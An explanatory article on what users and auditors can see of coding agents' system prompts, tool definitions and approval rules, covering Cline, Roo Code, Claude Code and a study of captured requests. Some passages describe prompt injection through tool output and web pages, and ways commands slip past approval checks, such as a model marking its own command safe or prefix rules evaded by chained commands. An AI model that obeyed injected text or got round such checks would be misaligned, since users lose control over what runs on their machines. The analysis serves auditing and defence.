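# Open-source and proprietary coding agents: what users and auditors can see of system prompts and tool behaviour

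## What a coding agent is and what its user cannot see

A coding agent is a program that gives a language model tools for reading, editing and running code. A developer describes a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. The agent then repeatedly inspects the project, changes files and runs commands on the developer's machine until the model's output indicates that the task is done. Codex from OpenAI, Claude Code from Anthropic and Antigravity CLI from Google do this in a terminal. Cursor and GitHub Copilot are better known as part of a code editor.

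A coding agent usually runs on two machines. The client, also called the harness, runs on the user's machine, where it builds the requests to the model and carries out the actions that come back. The model runs on the servers of another party, the provider. Much more text passes between them than the user typed. The client places a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, before the user's words. It also sends tool definitions, each giving the name, description and argument format of an action the model may request. Paixão, Tavares and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, call everything the client adds to the user's prompt the instruction stack. They recorded it for five agents and found it "largely unexposed to users".

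During 2025 and 2026, users, security researchers and academics read, intercepted or reconstructed some parts of these systems, and makers refused to show them others. What they could learn depended on which part they examined.

### One turn, from request to result

Suppose a project contains a function that adds sales tax to a price, and its test fails. The user types "Run tests and fix any failures", an example command from the documentation of Cline, an open-source agent. What happens next differs in detail between products. The steps below are those of Codex, because *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, by OpenAI engineer Bolin (2026), describes them in detail and includes samples of the data.

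The client first assembles a request with three main fields. One holds the system prompt, which the client reads from a file if the user has named one in the configuration and otherwise takes from text that ships with the client. Another lists the tools: a shell tool for running commands, a planning tool, web search, and any tools from outside programs that the user has connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for this purpose. The last holds the conversation, which starts with a message from the client about file permissions and when to ask for approval. The client then adds any standing instructions from the user's files, a note of the working directory and type of shell, and finally the user's sentence about the tests.

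OpenAI's server turns this request into the text that the model processes. The server sets the order of the text's opening parts and adds its own system message, while the client determines the tools and the instructions. The model can then produce either a closing message or a tool call, which is a request that the client perform one action. Here it produces a shell tool call to run the test suite in the project's directory. The call is only structured text, so nothing has happened on the user's machine yet.

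At the approval step the client runs the call, asks the user or refuses. Much depends on a setting that many users never open. In Antigravity CLI it has four values, which Google's *Hands-on with Antigravity CLI* explains:

- "request-review", the default, pauses before any command, file change or call to an outside service that the user has not approved beforehand.
- "proceed-in-sandbox" runs commands without asking, but in an isolated container that cannot change the machine's own files or reach the local network.
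- "always-proceed" runs commands and writes files directly on the machine and never asks.
- "strict" lets only reading tools run freely.

A user on the default setting would therefore see the test command and approve it. The approval prompt shows the command but not the instructions that led the model to propose it.

The client then runs the tests and appends the result to the conversation, for example that the test expected 110 and the function returned 100. Codex also appends the tool call, links it to the output with a shared identifier, and sends the whole conversation to the server again. The model next requests the file that contains the function, then an edit to it, then a second test run, and each call goes through the approval step. Once the tests pass, the model produces a message without a tool call, and the user can type again.

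Bolin uses "turn" for everything from the user's sentence to that closing message. Paixão and colleagues use it for one request together with the model's answer and the tool runs that follow. By this narrower definition, which separates the steps, the repair took five turns.

Each request repeats the conversation so far, so requests grow during a long task, but a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Clients therefore use compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a shorter representation so that work can continue. Codex does this automatically above a threshold. An agent can also hand part of a task to a subagent, a separate model session with its own request, which the user did not write either. Tools can return text from a source file comment, a web page or a bug report, and this text enters the conversation just as the user's own words do. Prompt injection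 occurs when the model treats such text as an instruction, although the user never gave it.

### Five layers that can be open or closed

People who call an agent "open" may be referring to any of five things: the client's source, the assembled request, the session log, the provider's server-side processing, or the model's weights. A maker can open some of these and not others.

The client's source contains the rules of the approval step, the templates for the system prompt and the telemetry code, which reports usage data to the client's maker. Readers can work out from it what the client would do in situations that have not yet come up. The source is less reliable for showing what the client sent on a particular day. Paixão and colleagues point out that agents assemble their requests at run time from several places, that some of the text may come from another project's library, and that a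 default setting or a hidden switch can determine whether the client includes it. Some clients also fetch settings or instructions from the maker's servers (remote configuration), and these can change the agent's behaviour without a new release.

The assembled request is the text that leaves the user's machine. Users can record it without the agent's source code by pointing the client at a local server instead of the provider's, a form of request interception. Paixão and colleagues used this method to capture requests from Claude Code, whose source is closed, and from four open-source agents. The user's words made up less than a thousandth of each agent's latest request. In the example of the failing test, a captured request would show whether the client had told the model to leave test files alone. But a capture is evidence only for the conditions in which it was made. The study's captures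 covered the first request in an empty directory, so they left out any instructions that a client loads later in a session.

A session log is the record of the conversation and its tool calls that the client stores on disk. It is the natural place to check whether the agent reran the tests or the model only reported that they passed. However, the client's maker chooses what goes into the log, and a log that records test runs can still omit the system prompt and the tool definitions.

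Publishing a coding agent's client code does not reveal how the server processes a request after it arrives. Anyone can read the Codex code that builds the request, but OpenAI controls the content of the system message that its server adds. Some of the model's reasoning also comes back to the client encrypted.

A model's weights are the numbers, produced by training, that it uses to compute its output. A user who runs a model with published weights on local hardware has the weights and also runs the server part. Cline supports this through programs such as Ollama, and all five layers are then on the user's machine. When Codex is used with OpenAI's models, its client is open but the processing and weights are closed, so calling an agent "open" does not specify which layers are open. Claude Code's source is closed, but a user can still record its requests.

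### Open-source and proprietary clients

Software is open source if its maker publishes the source under a licence that lets anyone read, use, modify and redistribute it. The maker of proprietary software reserves those rights and grants narrower ones, usually without publishing the source. Either kind can be paid or free of charge. Google moved individual users from the open-source Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI in 2026, and FOSS Force (2026) reported that a free tier would remain but the new client would not be open source.

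A client can have a public GitHub repository without being open source. Anthropic's public repository for Claude Code contains releases and a list of reported problems. Morph's *Is Claude Code Open Source?* quotes the repository's licence file, which reserves all rights, and correctly concludes that Claude Code is not open source. It also infers that the code is open to inspection because the repository is public, but a public repository need not contain the source code. Paixão and colleagues class Claude Code as closed-source and left it out of their search for the reasons behind changes, because its development repository is private. When Antigravity CLI appeared in May 2026, Google's public repository for it held a readme file, a changelog and an animated image, but no source code. Anyone who wants to review a client should therefore look for the code that builds the requests before turning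 to the licence.

Proprietary terms can restrict what a user does with the client as well as what the user can read. IT之家's *谷歌Antigravity为所有用户重置Gemini额度，允许从其他智能体框架调用AGY* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the Antigravity terms that Google revised around the start of December. The terms let developers call the unmodified client from other tools and run it without its interface, but prohibit them from modifying or bypassing it, or using its login credentials directly in third-party software. The ban on modification would seem to prevent an auditor from patching the client to print its own requests.

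The main agents stood as follows in December 2026, except that the model entries for Cursor and Copilot date from April.

| Agent | Client licence | Models it can use |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | Open source (Apache 2.0) | Models from many providers, any service compatible with OpenAI's interface, local models |
| OpenCode | Open source | Models from more than 75 providers, local models |
| Codex | Open source | OpenAI's models by default; any server that implements OpenAI's Responses API |
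| Claude Code | Proprietary | Anthropic's Claude models |
| Cursor | Proprietary | Models from several makers, Claude among them |
| GitHub Copilot | Mixed: the chat extension for the VS Code editor has been open source since 2025, the terminal client is proprietary | Models from several makers, Claude among them |
| Antigravity CLI | Proprietary | Google's Gemini 4 Neon, Carbon and Hydrogen; Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 |

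The entries for Cline and Codex are based largely on what their makers publish. For Claude Code, Anthropic reserves all rights in *Legal and compliance*, and the Chinese version of the page, *法律和合规*, lists Amazon Bedrock and Google Vertex as other ways to access the models. The figure for OpenCode comes from Kulpinski's entry in a software directory. Evidence on the models in Cursor and Copilot is thinner. A user's post on Google's developer forum, *Claude Opus 4.7 has been available for 24+ hours* (2026), listed both among the products that offered Claude Opus 4.7.

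Antigravity's list of models had changed only days earlier. Google withdrew Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon on 30 November, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌Antigravity转向多模型协作* (2026), and GPT-OSS, a model with published weights, had also gone from the menu. The same report describes Orchestrator, an option that divides a task between models, with one planning and another writing the code. Some users may not see the whole list. GadgetBond's *Google Antigravity adds Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5* (2026) limited the Claude models to "eligible" Google Cloud customers and developers, and the sample menu in Google's tutorial contains only Gemini models. 电脑商情在线's *上手Antigravity 2* (2026), a review in the Chinese trade press, found no way to connect a self-hosted model and judged the omission deliberate.

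### The black-box argument

The case against closed agents rests on four premises and a conclusion:

1. A coding agent acts with its user's privileges.
2. Its behaviour depends on text and code that the user has not seen.
3. The maker can change that text and code without notice.
4. The agent's outputs alone do not reveal them.
5. Therefore the user cannot give informed consent to what the agent does, check the maker's claims about it, or find the cause when something goes wrong.

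The first premise holds by default, but not necessarily. When a user starts Antigravity CLI in a new folder, it requests permission to "read, edit, and execute files here", and the settings screen in Google's tutorial shows the sandbox off and telemetry on. A sandbox limits what the agent can reach, but it may not cover every tool. Bolin explains that the Codex sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool, and that tools the user connects through MCP have to enforce their own limits.

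Experiments support the second premise. Paixão and colleagues cite research in which rewording a prompt shifted a model's accuracy, and in which changing a tool's description changed how often the model called it. They also cite a study of 35 releases of Qwen Code, an agent from Alibaba, in which the amount of text the agent processed and produced per task rose by about 70% even though the model stayed the same. The increase came from the client as a whole, so the study does not show how much of it was due to the prompt. Still, the result shows that users can't predict their bill from the model's name alone.

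The premise also applies, less strongly, to open-source agents. Their users can read the source, but the interface generally doesn't show the assembled instructions, and few users will look for them.

"Without notice" in the third premise does not apply to every change. Google announced inside the product, a week ahead, that it would withdraw the two Gemini models. The removal of a model from a menu is also easy to notice, whereas a reworded instruction does not show on the screen, and a change made through remote configuration does not alter the version number. Even when instructions are published, changes to them may still go unexplained. When Paixão and colleagues traced changes in the instruction stacks of the four open-source agents to their development records, only 48% of the units they examined gave a reason for the change to the stack itself.

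A user of Antigravity who had selected Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked the agent which model it was using, and it named Gemini 2.0 Flash. The user's forum post, *Mistery Antigravity model usage*, asks whether the product really ran Sonnet or only displayed the name. The agent's answer could not settle this because a language model can be wrong about its own identity, so the user needed information from outside the conversation. According to a reply in another thread on the same forum, *How can I know what model I'm actually using?*, Antigravity runs Gemini models in the background for jobs such as indexing the code, whichever model the user has picked for the main work. This could partly explain the agent's answer.

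Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion also assumes that consent, checking and diagnosis require seeing the internals. Critics mostly object to this assumption. They argue that the model is opaque anyway, so a user who had read every line of the client still could not say why the model chose one edit over another. Sandboxes and outside testing may substitute for reading the internals, since a container limits the damage whatever the system prompt contains, and a tester can measure how an agent behaves without knowing why. Secrecy also protects commercial work. Haldar's *The Mac-vs-PC Story Playing out in CLI Agents* attributes a significant part of Claude Code's effectiveness to its harness, "the secret sauce they're not giving away". Secrecy hinders attackers too, because a published approval rule is easier to circumvent than one they have to guess.

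## Reading the prompts and tools of Cline and Roo Code

Cline and Roo Code are related open-source coding agents for the VS Code editor. Their users can look up much of what a Claude Code user has to intercept, including the system prompt, the tool definitions and the rules of the approval step. Roo Code's developers stopped work on it in May 2026, and Cline's developers finished replacing the core of its client in August.

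### From Claude Dev to Cline, Roo Code and its forks

Cline's developers built the first version in 2024, just after Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They called it Claude Dev, according to notes by Chimera, a project that imitates the designs of several coding agents. By Cline's count, more than 11 million developers have installed the VS Code extension.

Roo Code, first named Roo Cline, began as a fork of Cline (a copy that other developers changed and released separately). It had 3 million installs and 24,100 stars on GitHub when it closed, according to VibeCodeHQ's *Roo Code Is Shutting Down* (2026). On 20 April 2026, Roo Code (2026) announced that it would shut down on 15 May, explaining that the team did not believe code editors were "the future of coding". On 15 May the team closed its hosted services and archived the repository, making it read-only. The extension stayed on VS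 Code's marketplace, but Kilo warns in *Roo Code shut down* that it will get no more bug fixes or model updates.

Roo Code's open-source Apache 2.0 licence is perpetual and irrevocable, so people kept the right to work with the code after the repository was archived. Anyone who redistributes the code must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence does not cover the Roo Code name or entitle users to fixes. A surviving copy of Roo Code 3.16 includes build instructions, with one command that packages the source into a file VS Code can install directly. People who paid a model provider through their own account could also carry on, but customers of Roo Code's hosted services could not, because the licence for the client's code does not oblige anyone to keep the servers running.

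Several forks of Roo Code continue. Kilo started from Roo Code in 2025 and still offers an older 5.x extension with the Roo-derived code (Kilo, 2026). It rebuilt its current extension on OpenCode's engine and released it in April 2026, so users can learn little about that version from a review of Roo Code. Zoo Code is another fork, and Specsmith's *Zoo Code / Roo Code Integration* configures both Zoo Code and Roo Code through the same `.roo` directory. Roo Code recommended Cline to users who wanted an open-source extension, but Kilo's migration guide for the same users lists no recommendation.

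### How Cline assembles a request

Cline changed its design in the summer of 2026. The best outside description of the old design is Qureshi (2026), *I Read the Source Code of Four AI Coding Agents*, dated 31 March. Qureshi found a component called `PromptRegistry`, which held variants of the system prompt for different model families. Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini each got their own wording of the same instruction, and other models got a generic one.

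The tool format also varied by model. For models that could not make structured tool calls, Cline described every tool in the system prompt. The model wrote its request as ordinary text between XML tags, such as one pair around a file's path and another around its new content, and the client searched the text for the tags. Cline sent newer Anthropic and OpenAI models native tool definitions in the API request's tools field instead. An old copy of Cline's prompt begins by telling the model that its tools run "upon the user's approval" and that it may use one per message.

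Because of these variants, a user who switched from Claude to Gemini also changed the prompt. Anyone who compared two models inside Cline was comparing two combinations of model and prompt, which is easy to miss without the source code.

The new design is built on the Cline SDK, a library that other programs can also use to run an agent. Cline's *Packages* divides it into four parts:

| Package | What a reader finds there |
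|---|---|
| `@cline/core` | Sessions, storage, built-in tools, approvals, telemetry |
| `@cline/agents` | The loop that alternates between the model and the tools |
| `@cline/llms` | Connections to providers and the catalogue of models |
| `@cline/shared` | Common formats, such as those for tools and tool policies |

The program that starts a session passes `@cline/core` a system prompt, a mode and the name of a model. The example in Cline's readme for the package uses the prompt "You are a concise assistant." and the mode "act". A reader who wants to know what a VS Code user's model receives therefore has to trace both how the extension fills in these fields and what the core adds. Cline's unfinished documentation for the SDK lists a watcher for the user's instruction files and a default compaction policy among the parts of a running agent.

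Cline has two modes. In Plan mode, the agent reads the project, asks questions and proposes a strategy, and in Act mode it carries the strategy out. Brethof AI's *Cline for VS Code review* (October 2026, covering version 4.1.24) found that Plan mode cannot edit files. A client can enforce such a rule by withholding the editing tools or refusing their calls. It can also just instruct the model not to edit, which is much weaker. The SDK has a setting that hides a tool from the model completely. Anyone relying on Plan mode as a safeguard should check in the source that the extension uses this setting or an equivalent block.

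In the SDK, a tool consists of a definition and a function that performs the action. Cline's readme gives the example of a tool named `deploy`, with the description "Deploy the current branch to staging." and one argument for the environment. The model receives only the definition, while the function stays on the user's machine. A reader of the source can compare the two and notice, for example, a function that does something missing from the tool's description. This comparison isn't possible from a captured request alone, because the request contains only the definition.

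Some of the text sent to the model comes from outside Cline's repository. The client automatically loads project rules, typically coding standards or test requirements, from `.clinerules` files, and the model can load further rules, called skills, when it needs them. MCP servers add tools with names and descriptions written by the servers' own developers. If a session starts without a project, Cline's core creates a folder containing an `AGENTS.md` file with text instructing the agent to treat the session as a chat. A full account of one request therefore requires the user's project and MCP servers as well as Cline's source.

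During Cline's migration to a new extension, which extension a user ran also depended on a remote switch. The first attempt at the migration went so badly that the developers withdrew it at once. VS Code's marketplace delivers each release to everyone and does not let a publisher go back to a lower version number. For the second attempt, Cline packed the old and new extensions into one release with a small loader. Each time a window launched, the loader picked one of them according to a stored setting, which the client updated from a feature flag on the analytics service PostHog. If the new extension crashed at startup, the loader started the old one and kept that machine on it.

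For nearly a month, remote configuration meant that two users of the open-source client with the same version number could be running different agent loops with different prompts and tool formats. The loader's rule was fixed in code, but users still had to find out which extension had started on their own machines. The rollout reached 100% on 23 August 2026.

Cline used the split to compare the two designs. When each had about half the users, 6.34% of tasks on the old design stopped because the model had made three mistakes in a row, against 0.62% on the new one. The improvement was larger for open-weight models, whose weights are published. Cline blames many of the old failures on its own harness, since models in 2026 are trained to make native tool calls and the XML format led to parsing errors and retries. Machines that had crashed on the new extension counted towards the old group, but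 they can hardly explain a tenfold difference. The measure covers malformed tool calls, failed edits and responses that led nowhere, so it shows how often the agent got stuck but is weak evidence of whether the finished code was correct.

### Modes, previews and prompt replacement in Roo Code

Roo Code had more modes than Cline and let users write their own. Roo Code's *Prompt Structure* identifies `SYSTEM_PROMPT`, in `src/core/prompts/system.ts`, as the function that built the system prompt. The function combined the mode's role description with tool descriptions, operating rules, a list of modes, details of the user's system and any custom instructions. The client regenerated this text at each interaction.

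Along with the user's typed messages, the client also sent the names of open files, the cursor position, recently modified files and the output of active terminals. From this list, a user could predict that a password printed in a terminal might reach the provider, even if nobody mentioned it in the chat.

Roo Code's *Customizing Modes* gives the example of a documentation mode whose role description makes the model a technical writer. The mode can read files, use the browser and edit only files whose names end in `.md` or `.mdx`. The role description goes at the start of the system prompt, and custom instructions go near the end. If the model tries to edit any other type of file, the client blocks the edit and returns an error with the permitted pattern and the attempted path. But the pattern applies to the editing tools, so a mode that can also run shell commands could presumably change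 the blocked files from the command line. A restricted mode should therefore not have permission to run them.

A project could define modes in a file called `.roomodes`. If one had the same name as a built-in mode, such as Code, or a mode in the user's global settings, the project's version replaced it entirely. An unfamiliar repository could therefore change the role description and permissions of the mode its user relied on most, which was a good reason to read the file before starting the agent.

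Roo Code users could see the system prompt without reading TypeScript, in a preview with a button to copy it. Roo Code's changelog records a fix for a bug that made the button copy the Code mode's prompt whichever mode the user had selected. A preview depends on separate code that can have errors, so an auditor who needs to know what the client sent should capture the request.

For about a year, Roo Code users could replace the whole system prompt. Version 3.7.8 introduced the option on 27 February 2025 (Roo Code, 2025). Users created a file in the project's `.roo` folder, named `system-prompt-` followed by the mode's short name, and the client used its content instead of the built-in prompt. The release notes warned that this bypassed built-in safeguards, and Roo Code later displayed a warning in the chat box whenever such a file was active. Version 3.48.0 removed the option on 17 February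 2026 (Roo Code, 2026).

One user, StellaHermes, had come to depend on the override for four academic research modes with prompts of 1,300 to 2,300 lines each, as described in the feature request *Restore system-prompt-{mode-slug} Override Capability for Custom Modes*. With the built-in prompt back in place, the model received conflicting instructions, so StellaHermes returned to an older version without the later fixes. The licence also allowed anyone to edit the `SYSTEM_PROMPT` function and build the extension themselves. Kilo's fork documented the same kind of override under the name *Footgun Prompting*, with a warning that careless changes could break tool use.

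### A shell command from tool call to execution

Suppose the failing sales-tax test belongs to a JavaScript project, and the model proposes `npm test`, the usual command for running the tests.

In Cline's old design, the model itself judged whether the command was risky. Its tool call contained the command and a flag named `requires_approval`. Cline's *Auto Approve & YOLO Mode* explains that there was no fixed list of safe commands. It gives `npm test` and `git status` as commands that the model commonly marked as safe, and `npm install` and `rm -rf` as commands that commonly required approval, but adds that these are "examples, not guarantees". The client then combined the flag with the user's settings:

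| User's setting | Model marked the command safe | Model asked for approval |
|---|---|---|
| No auto-approval for commands | Client asks | Client asks |
| "Execute safe commands" | Client runs it | Client asks |
| "Execute all commands" as well | Client runs it | Client runs it |
| YOLO mode | Client runs it | Client runs it |

Qureshi also found a `CommandPermissionController` in the source, which flagged shell operators that redirect output or join commands, such as `>`, `|` and `&&`. The client therefore applied some fixed rules in addition to the model's judgement.

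If the client requested approval, the user saw the command and could approve or reject it. After approval, the client ran the command in the terminal and returned the output to the model. With "Execute safe commands" switched on, `npm test` would normally have run without a request for approval.

This arrangement is weaker than users might expect from the settings menu. `npm test` runs whatever script the project's `package.json` file defines as its test, so the command looks the same whether that script runs tests or deletes a folder. The model that writes the command also rates its risk, so a prompt injection that gets it to run something harmful could also get it to set the flag to safe. Security researchers have reported vulnerabilities in Cline.

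In the SDK, the program that starts the session controls the approval of tool calls. Cline's *Permission Handling* describes a policy for each tool. If the policy for `run_commands` sets `autoApprove` to true, the command runs at once. If it is false, the client passes the tool's name and input to a function called `requestToolApproval`, which approves or rejects the call. This function can ask a person or apply its own rules. If the call is rejected, the model receives a rejection message and can ask the user, try another tool or give up on that part of the task.

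A tool without a policy runs automatically. A developer who builds on the SDK and forgets to set a policy for `run_commands` gets an agent that executes shell commands without asking, and a tool from a newly connected MCP server would also run automatically. The VS Code extension can set its own policies, and Brethof AI found in October that it acted on the user's approval.

The documentation also has a mistake in one of its samples. The sample handler is supposed to approve harmless commands automatically by checking whether the input starts with one of seven safe prefixes, such as `ls`, `find` and `git status`. But it first converts the input to JSON, a text format in which an object starts with a brace and a string with a quotation mark, so the check never succeeds. The handler then prints "Approval needed" but refuses the command without asking anyone.

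The sample is safe as written, but useless. If a developer corrected it to compare the command itself, it would become dangerous, because `find . -delete` starts with `find` but deletes files, and `ls && rm -rf build` starts with `ls` but also deletes `build`.

The same documentation suggests a compromise in which reading, searching and fetching web pages need no approval, but edits and commands do. Allowing fetches without approval is questionable because a web page can contain a prompt injection, and the address the agent requests can carry project data to someone else's server.

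YOLO mode removed the requests for approval that remained in the old design. Ticking one checkbox, with no confirmation dialog, approved file changes anywhere on the system, all commands, browser actions and MCP tools. It also let the model switch from Plan mode, where it couldn't edit, to Act mode without asking. Roo Code had a comparable shortcut, a wildcard that approved every command.

### What users can do with the source

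A user who knows these rules can predict how the client will respond to each of the model's choices, though not what the model will choose. For example, before opening an untrusted repository, they can work out which files will enter the prompt and which tool calls the client will run without asking the user.

Users can also change the instructions. A `.clinerules` file adds to the prompt, a program built on the SDK supplies its own, and a fork can alter anything. But a fork has to keep up with later releases, which is more work than most users will want to do just to delete a paragraph. Roo Code's settings offered smaller adjustments. Version 2.2.39 let users leave out the sections on MCP, and Roo Code (2025) made the instructions for creating modes optional in version 3.8.4 to save tokens, the units in which providers measure and charge for text.

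These options help explain an agent's cost. Since every request repeats the standing instructions, a long prompt adds to the bill throughout a task. Cline displays the tokens and cost of each request and of the whole task. Users can read the source to see what makes up the part of the total they did not type. They can then remove an idle MCP server or shorten a rule file and compare the next request.

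Choice of provider is a separate matter from open licensing, which makes that choice easier but does not guarantee it. *Cline Desktop* (Garg, 2026) lists more than 50 providers and the option of using different models for Plan and Act, so a user can plan with an expensive model and edit with a cheaper one.

Telemetry uses another channel and has to be checked separately. In the version that Brethof AI reviewed, usage reporting was on by default, and users had to switch it off in the settings. Cline's account of the migration names some of the data it collects, such as crashes of the new extension and the event `task.mistake_limit_reached`, with a label for the old or new design. DepScope (2026), a service that tracks software packages, lists the libraries that `@cline/core` uses, including one that reads a machine's identifier and several that export logs, measurements and traces over the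 network. These libraries mean that the client could send such data, but they don't prove that it does. The telemetry code would show which fields Cline fills in and when, and a recording of the network traffic can confirm this for a particular machine.

### Cline's case for openness

Cline presents openness as a way to widen access to AI. In an interview reported in *AI coding harness openness drives Cline's open-weight growth* (Faye, 2026), its chief executive, Renee Huang, argued that AI should not belong only to people who can afford it. In her view, an open harness lets users pick a cheaper model when a task does not need the best one. Huang also cited a twentyfold rise in Cline's token use over four months. Cline stands to benefit from this argument because it offers hosted access to more than 300 models. The interview took place at a conference held by CoreWeave, whose servers process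 much of Cline's traffic. The rise in use shows that customers want the product, and perhaps cheap models, but it does not show that they value being able to read the source.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks for agents that work in a terminal, Garg reports that the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 82.02% in Cline, 76.4% in OpenCode and 71.9% in Hermes. Cline also led with the three other models in the comparison. These scores are evidence that the design of a harness matters, which a proprietary maker could also claim. They don't show that being open source improves performance, because OpenCode is open source too.

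A stronger argument for openness is that outsiders can check the client without the maker's permission. Kilo makes this argument for its fork in its comparison with Roo Code, inviting users to "inspect every prompt". Qureshi's reading shows that outsiders can do this, but GitHub stars and installs don't show how many do, since people can star or install a project without reading any of it. Qureshi's essay covers the architecture of four agents, which is useful for orientation but does not replace a security audit. Using the software can also reveal some faults sooner than reading it. Brethof AI ran the extension and found that its checkpoints, the saved states for undoing changes, failed silently in a new project without a commit.

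Reviews of Cline also become outdated quickly. Less than five months after Qureshi's essay, Cline had moved all its users to a different core. By June 2026, DepScope had counted 42 versions of one of the new packages, `@cline/core`, including nightly builds, although the package had first appeared in May. A reviewer therefore has to name the version reviewed, and a user has to check that the installed package matches it, since an attacker once published a malicious Cline package. Roo Code's final version will not change, so a review of it stays accurate, but the original team will not fix any flaws that reviewers find.

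Some of Cline's products and services remain closed or lie outside the client's source. According to its readme from the migration period, the company was not publishing the source of its plugin for JetBrains, another family of code editors. An architecture document by Cline marks a package for enterprise customers as internal. Cline's hosted service routes requests through its own server before they reach the model's provider, and the client's source does not show how that server processes them. Users can avoid this server by connecting to a provider directly or running a local model.

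## What 1,886 releases of five agents sent to their models

Paixão and colleagues recorded what five agents sent to their models in almost every stable release up to August 2026. The agents were the closed-source Claude Code and the open-source Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and OpenCode. The recordings show how large the instruction stacks have become and how they changed between releases.

### How the researchers captured the requests

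The researchers collected 1,911 releases from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. They ran each release once in a fresh container with a new home directory and an empty working directory. A script pointed the client at a local server instead of the provider's and submitted the sentence "I AM THE USER PROMPT", which made the user's words easy to find in the recorded request.

Some clients first send the user's words to a smaller helper model, for example to title the session. The local server answered those requests with a fixed title, then recorded the first request to the main model. It did this for 1,886 releases. Most of the 25 failures were OpenCode releases that could not initialise the model provider in this set-up, and seven releases had broken packages or binaries.

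This form of request interception works on any client that sends readable text to an address the user can set.

| Agent | Releases captured | Change in request size, first to latest release | Tool definitions in latest request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 493 | 2.3 times as large | 77.4% |
| Codex | 174 | 7.8 times as large | 40.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 192 | 1.4 times as large | 18.9% |
| OpenCode | 907 | Almost a quarter smaller | 63.2% |
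| Qwen Code | 120 | 4.5 times as large | 72.3% |

### Inside Claude Code's latest request

The latest Claude Code release in the study, version 2.1.243, sent a first request of 74,078 characters. The breakdown below uses the study's figures, except for the second and fourth rows, which were calculated from them by subtraction.

| Part of the request | Characters | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Description of one tool, Workflow | 19,290 | 26.0% |
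| Rest of the 20 tool definitions | 38,056 | 51.4% |
| System prompt | 9,517 | 12.8% |
| Client's other messages, settings and data syntax | 7,194 | 9.7% |
| User's prompt | 21 | 0.03% |

Someone who obtained only the system prompt would therefore have about an eighth of the request. The tool definitions total 57,346 characters and also contain rules of behaviour. The description of the Workflow tool is longer than all of Claude Code's instruction text outside the tool definitions. It permits the model to use the tool only when the user explicitly asks for several agents to work together. The client sent this description even though the test prompt contained no such request.

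The user's share is so small partly because the test prompt was short, but even a 1,000-character task description would have made up little more than 1% of the request. The other agents' latest requests ranged from 29,387 characters in OpenCode to 124,873 in Qwen Code.

The researchers also divided the instruction text outside the tool definitions into sentences and had a language model label each one by function. Its labels matched those of human reviewers on 93.4% of a test sample. For the median release of each agent, guidance on communication, engineering and tool use made up roughly three quarters of this text. Rules on permissions and operations that are hard to reverse made up only 2% to 6%. This small share doesn't necessarily indicate neglect, since one short prohibition can matter more than pages of style advice, and the approval step can enforce limits in code that don't appear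 in the text sent to the model.

In the captured requests, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code put some of their own text in messages labelled "user". Both also sometimes add a model reply, "Got it. Thanks for the context!", that the model never produced. An auditor who relied on the labels would attribute the client's words to the user or the model.

### What changed between releases

Dates, version numbers and similar details differ between captures even when the instructions stay the same. After masking them, Paixão and colleagues found a change to the instruction text or tools in 544 of the 1,867 pairs of consecutive releases they could compare, or 29%. For each agent, five to ten updates accounted for half of all the characters edited.

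Much of this rewriting does not show up in the size of a request. Across the five agents, developers added 306,176 characters of instruction text in whole sentences and removed 263,685, a net gain of 42,491. Tool definitions could change more abruptly. Qwen Code 0.21.2 added 65,282 characters of them, about two thirds of that agent's net growth over the whole period.

Claude Code version 2.1.69 replaced 18 tool definitions with a single tool, ToolSearch, which the model could use to look up other tools when it needed them. The request shrank from 77,601 to 20,380 characters. Version 2.1.70 restored the definitions the next day, but the captures don't show why.

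Some changes could have affected the code that users received. Claude Code's rule on comments changed five times. The strictest version was "DO NOT ADD \*\*\*ANY\*\*\* COMMENTS unless asked", which appeared in 186 captures, from version 0.2.49 to 1.0.128. From version 2.1.154, the rule was instead to match the density of comments in the existing code. A developer who noticed sparser comments in 2025 might have blamed the model, although the client had sent it a rule against adding comments. The captures don't show how closely the model followed that rule.

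In 492 of the 493 Claude Code captures, the definition of the shell tool included an instruction to add a line naming Claude as co-author to each commit message, the note that accompanies a saved set of code changes. Researchers use that line to find code written with Claude Code. OpenCode had a similar instruction until August 2025, and the other three agents' captures contained no such instruction. Counting these lines could therefore make one agent look more active than another because their prompts differ.

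For a time, readers of OpenCode's public repository could also learn a good deal about Claude Code, a closed product. In June 2025, 87% of the segments (mostly single sentences) in OpenCode's instruction text appeared word for word in Claude Code's. Later that year, up to 90% matched Codex's. The overlap then mostly disappeared as developers revised the prompts, and by August 2026 at least 95% of each agent's segments appeared in none of the others.

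### Published changes without published reasons

For the four open-source agents, Paixão and colleagues traced the changes to the developers' records. They used another coding agent to search the code history and grouped the results into 496 units, made up of 440 pull requests (proposed sets of changes that developers can discuss before merging) and 56 commits outside any pull request. Human reviewers checked 798 of the links between changes and units and found 795 correct.

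Developers gave some reason in 444 units, or 90%. Of these, 208 explained only the program change that came with the new text, such as an added feature. The other 236, or 48% of all units, explained the change to the instructions themselves. Commits outside a pull request lacked a reason most often, at 38%, compared with 7% of pull requests.

This weakens the argument that openness helps people understand an agent. Readers of an open-source agent can find out when a rule was added and by whom, but they often cannot tell whether it still serves a purpose or was a workaround for an older model. Still, outsiders have less information about Claude Code because they cannot read its development records.

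Only 13 of the 496 units cited safety or security. Of the 24 units that changed rules on permissions or risky operations and gave a reason, two cited safety or security and 13 cited the model's behaviour. These figures probably understate the developers' concern with safety, because the categories depend on what people wrote. For example, one pull request fixed a case in which Gemini CLI could make changes when a user had only asked a question. The study counts this fix under model behaviour, but a user who got unwanted changes might well call it a safety problem. A security reviewer who searches the history for "safety" will therefore miss many relevant edits.

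### Recording a whole session

Individual developers had intercepted Claude Code's traffic before this study. In *cchistory*, Zechner (2025) describes a tool called claude-trace, which inserts a little code into the client and saves every request and response. The client still connects to Anthropic's servers, so the tool can record an entire working session instead of only the first request. But it requires modifying the running program, which some products' terms forbid.

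Claude Code already kept a session log on disk, but Zechner found that the log left out the system prompt, the tool definitions and the client's requests to Haiku, a smaller Claude model. Some of those requests only produced conversation titles and the whimsical messages users see while waiting.

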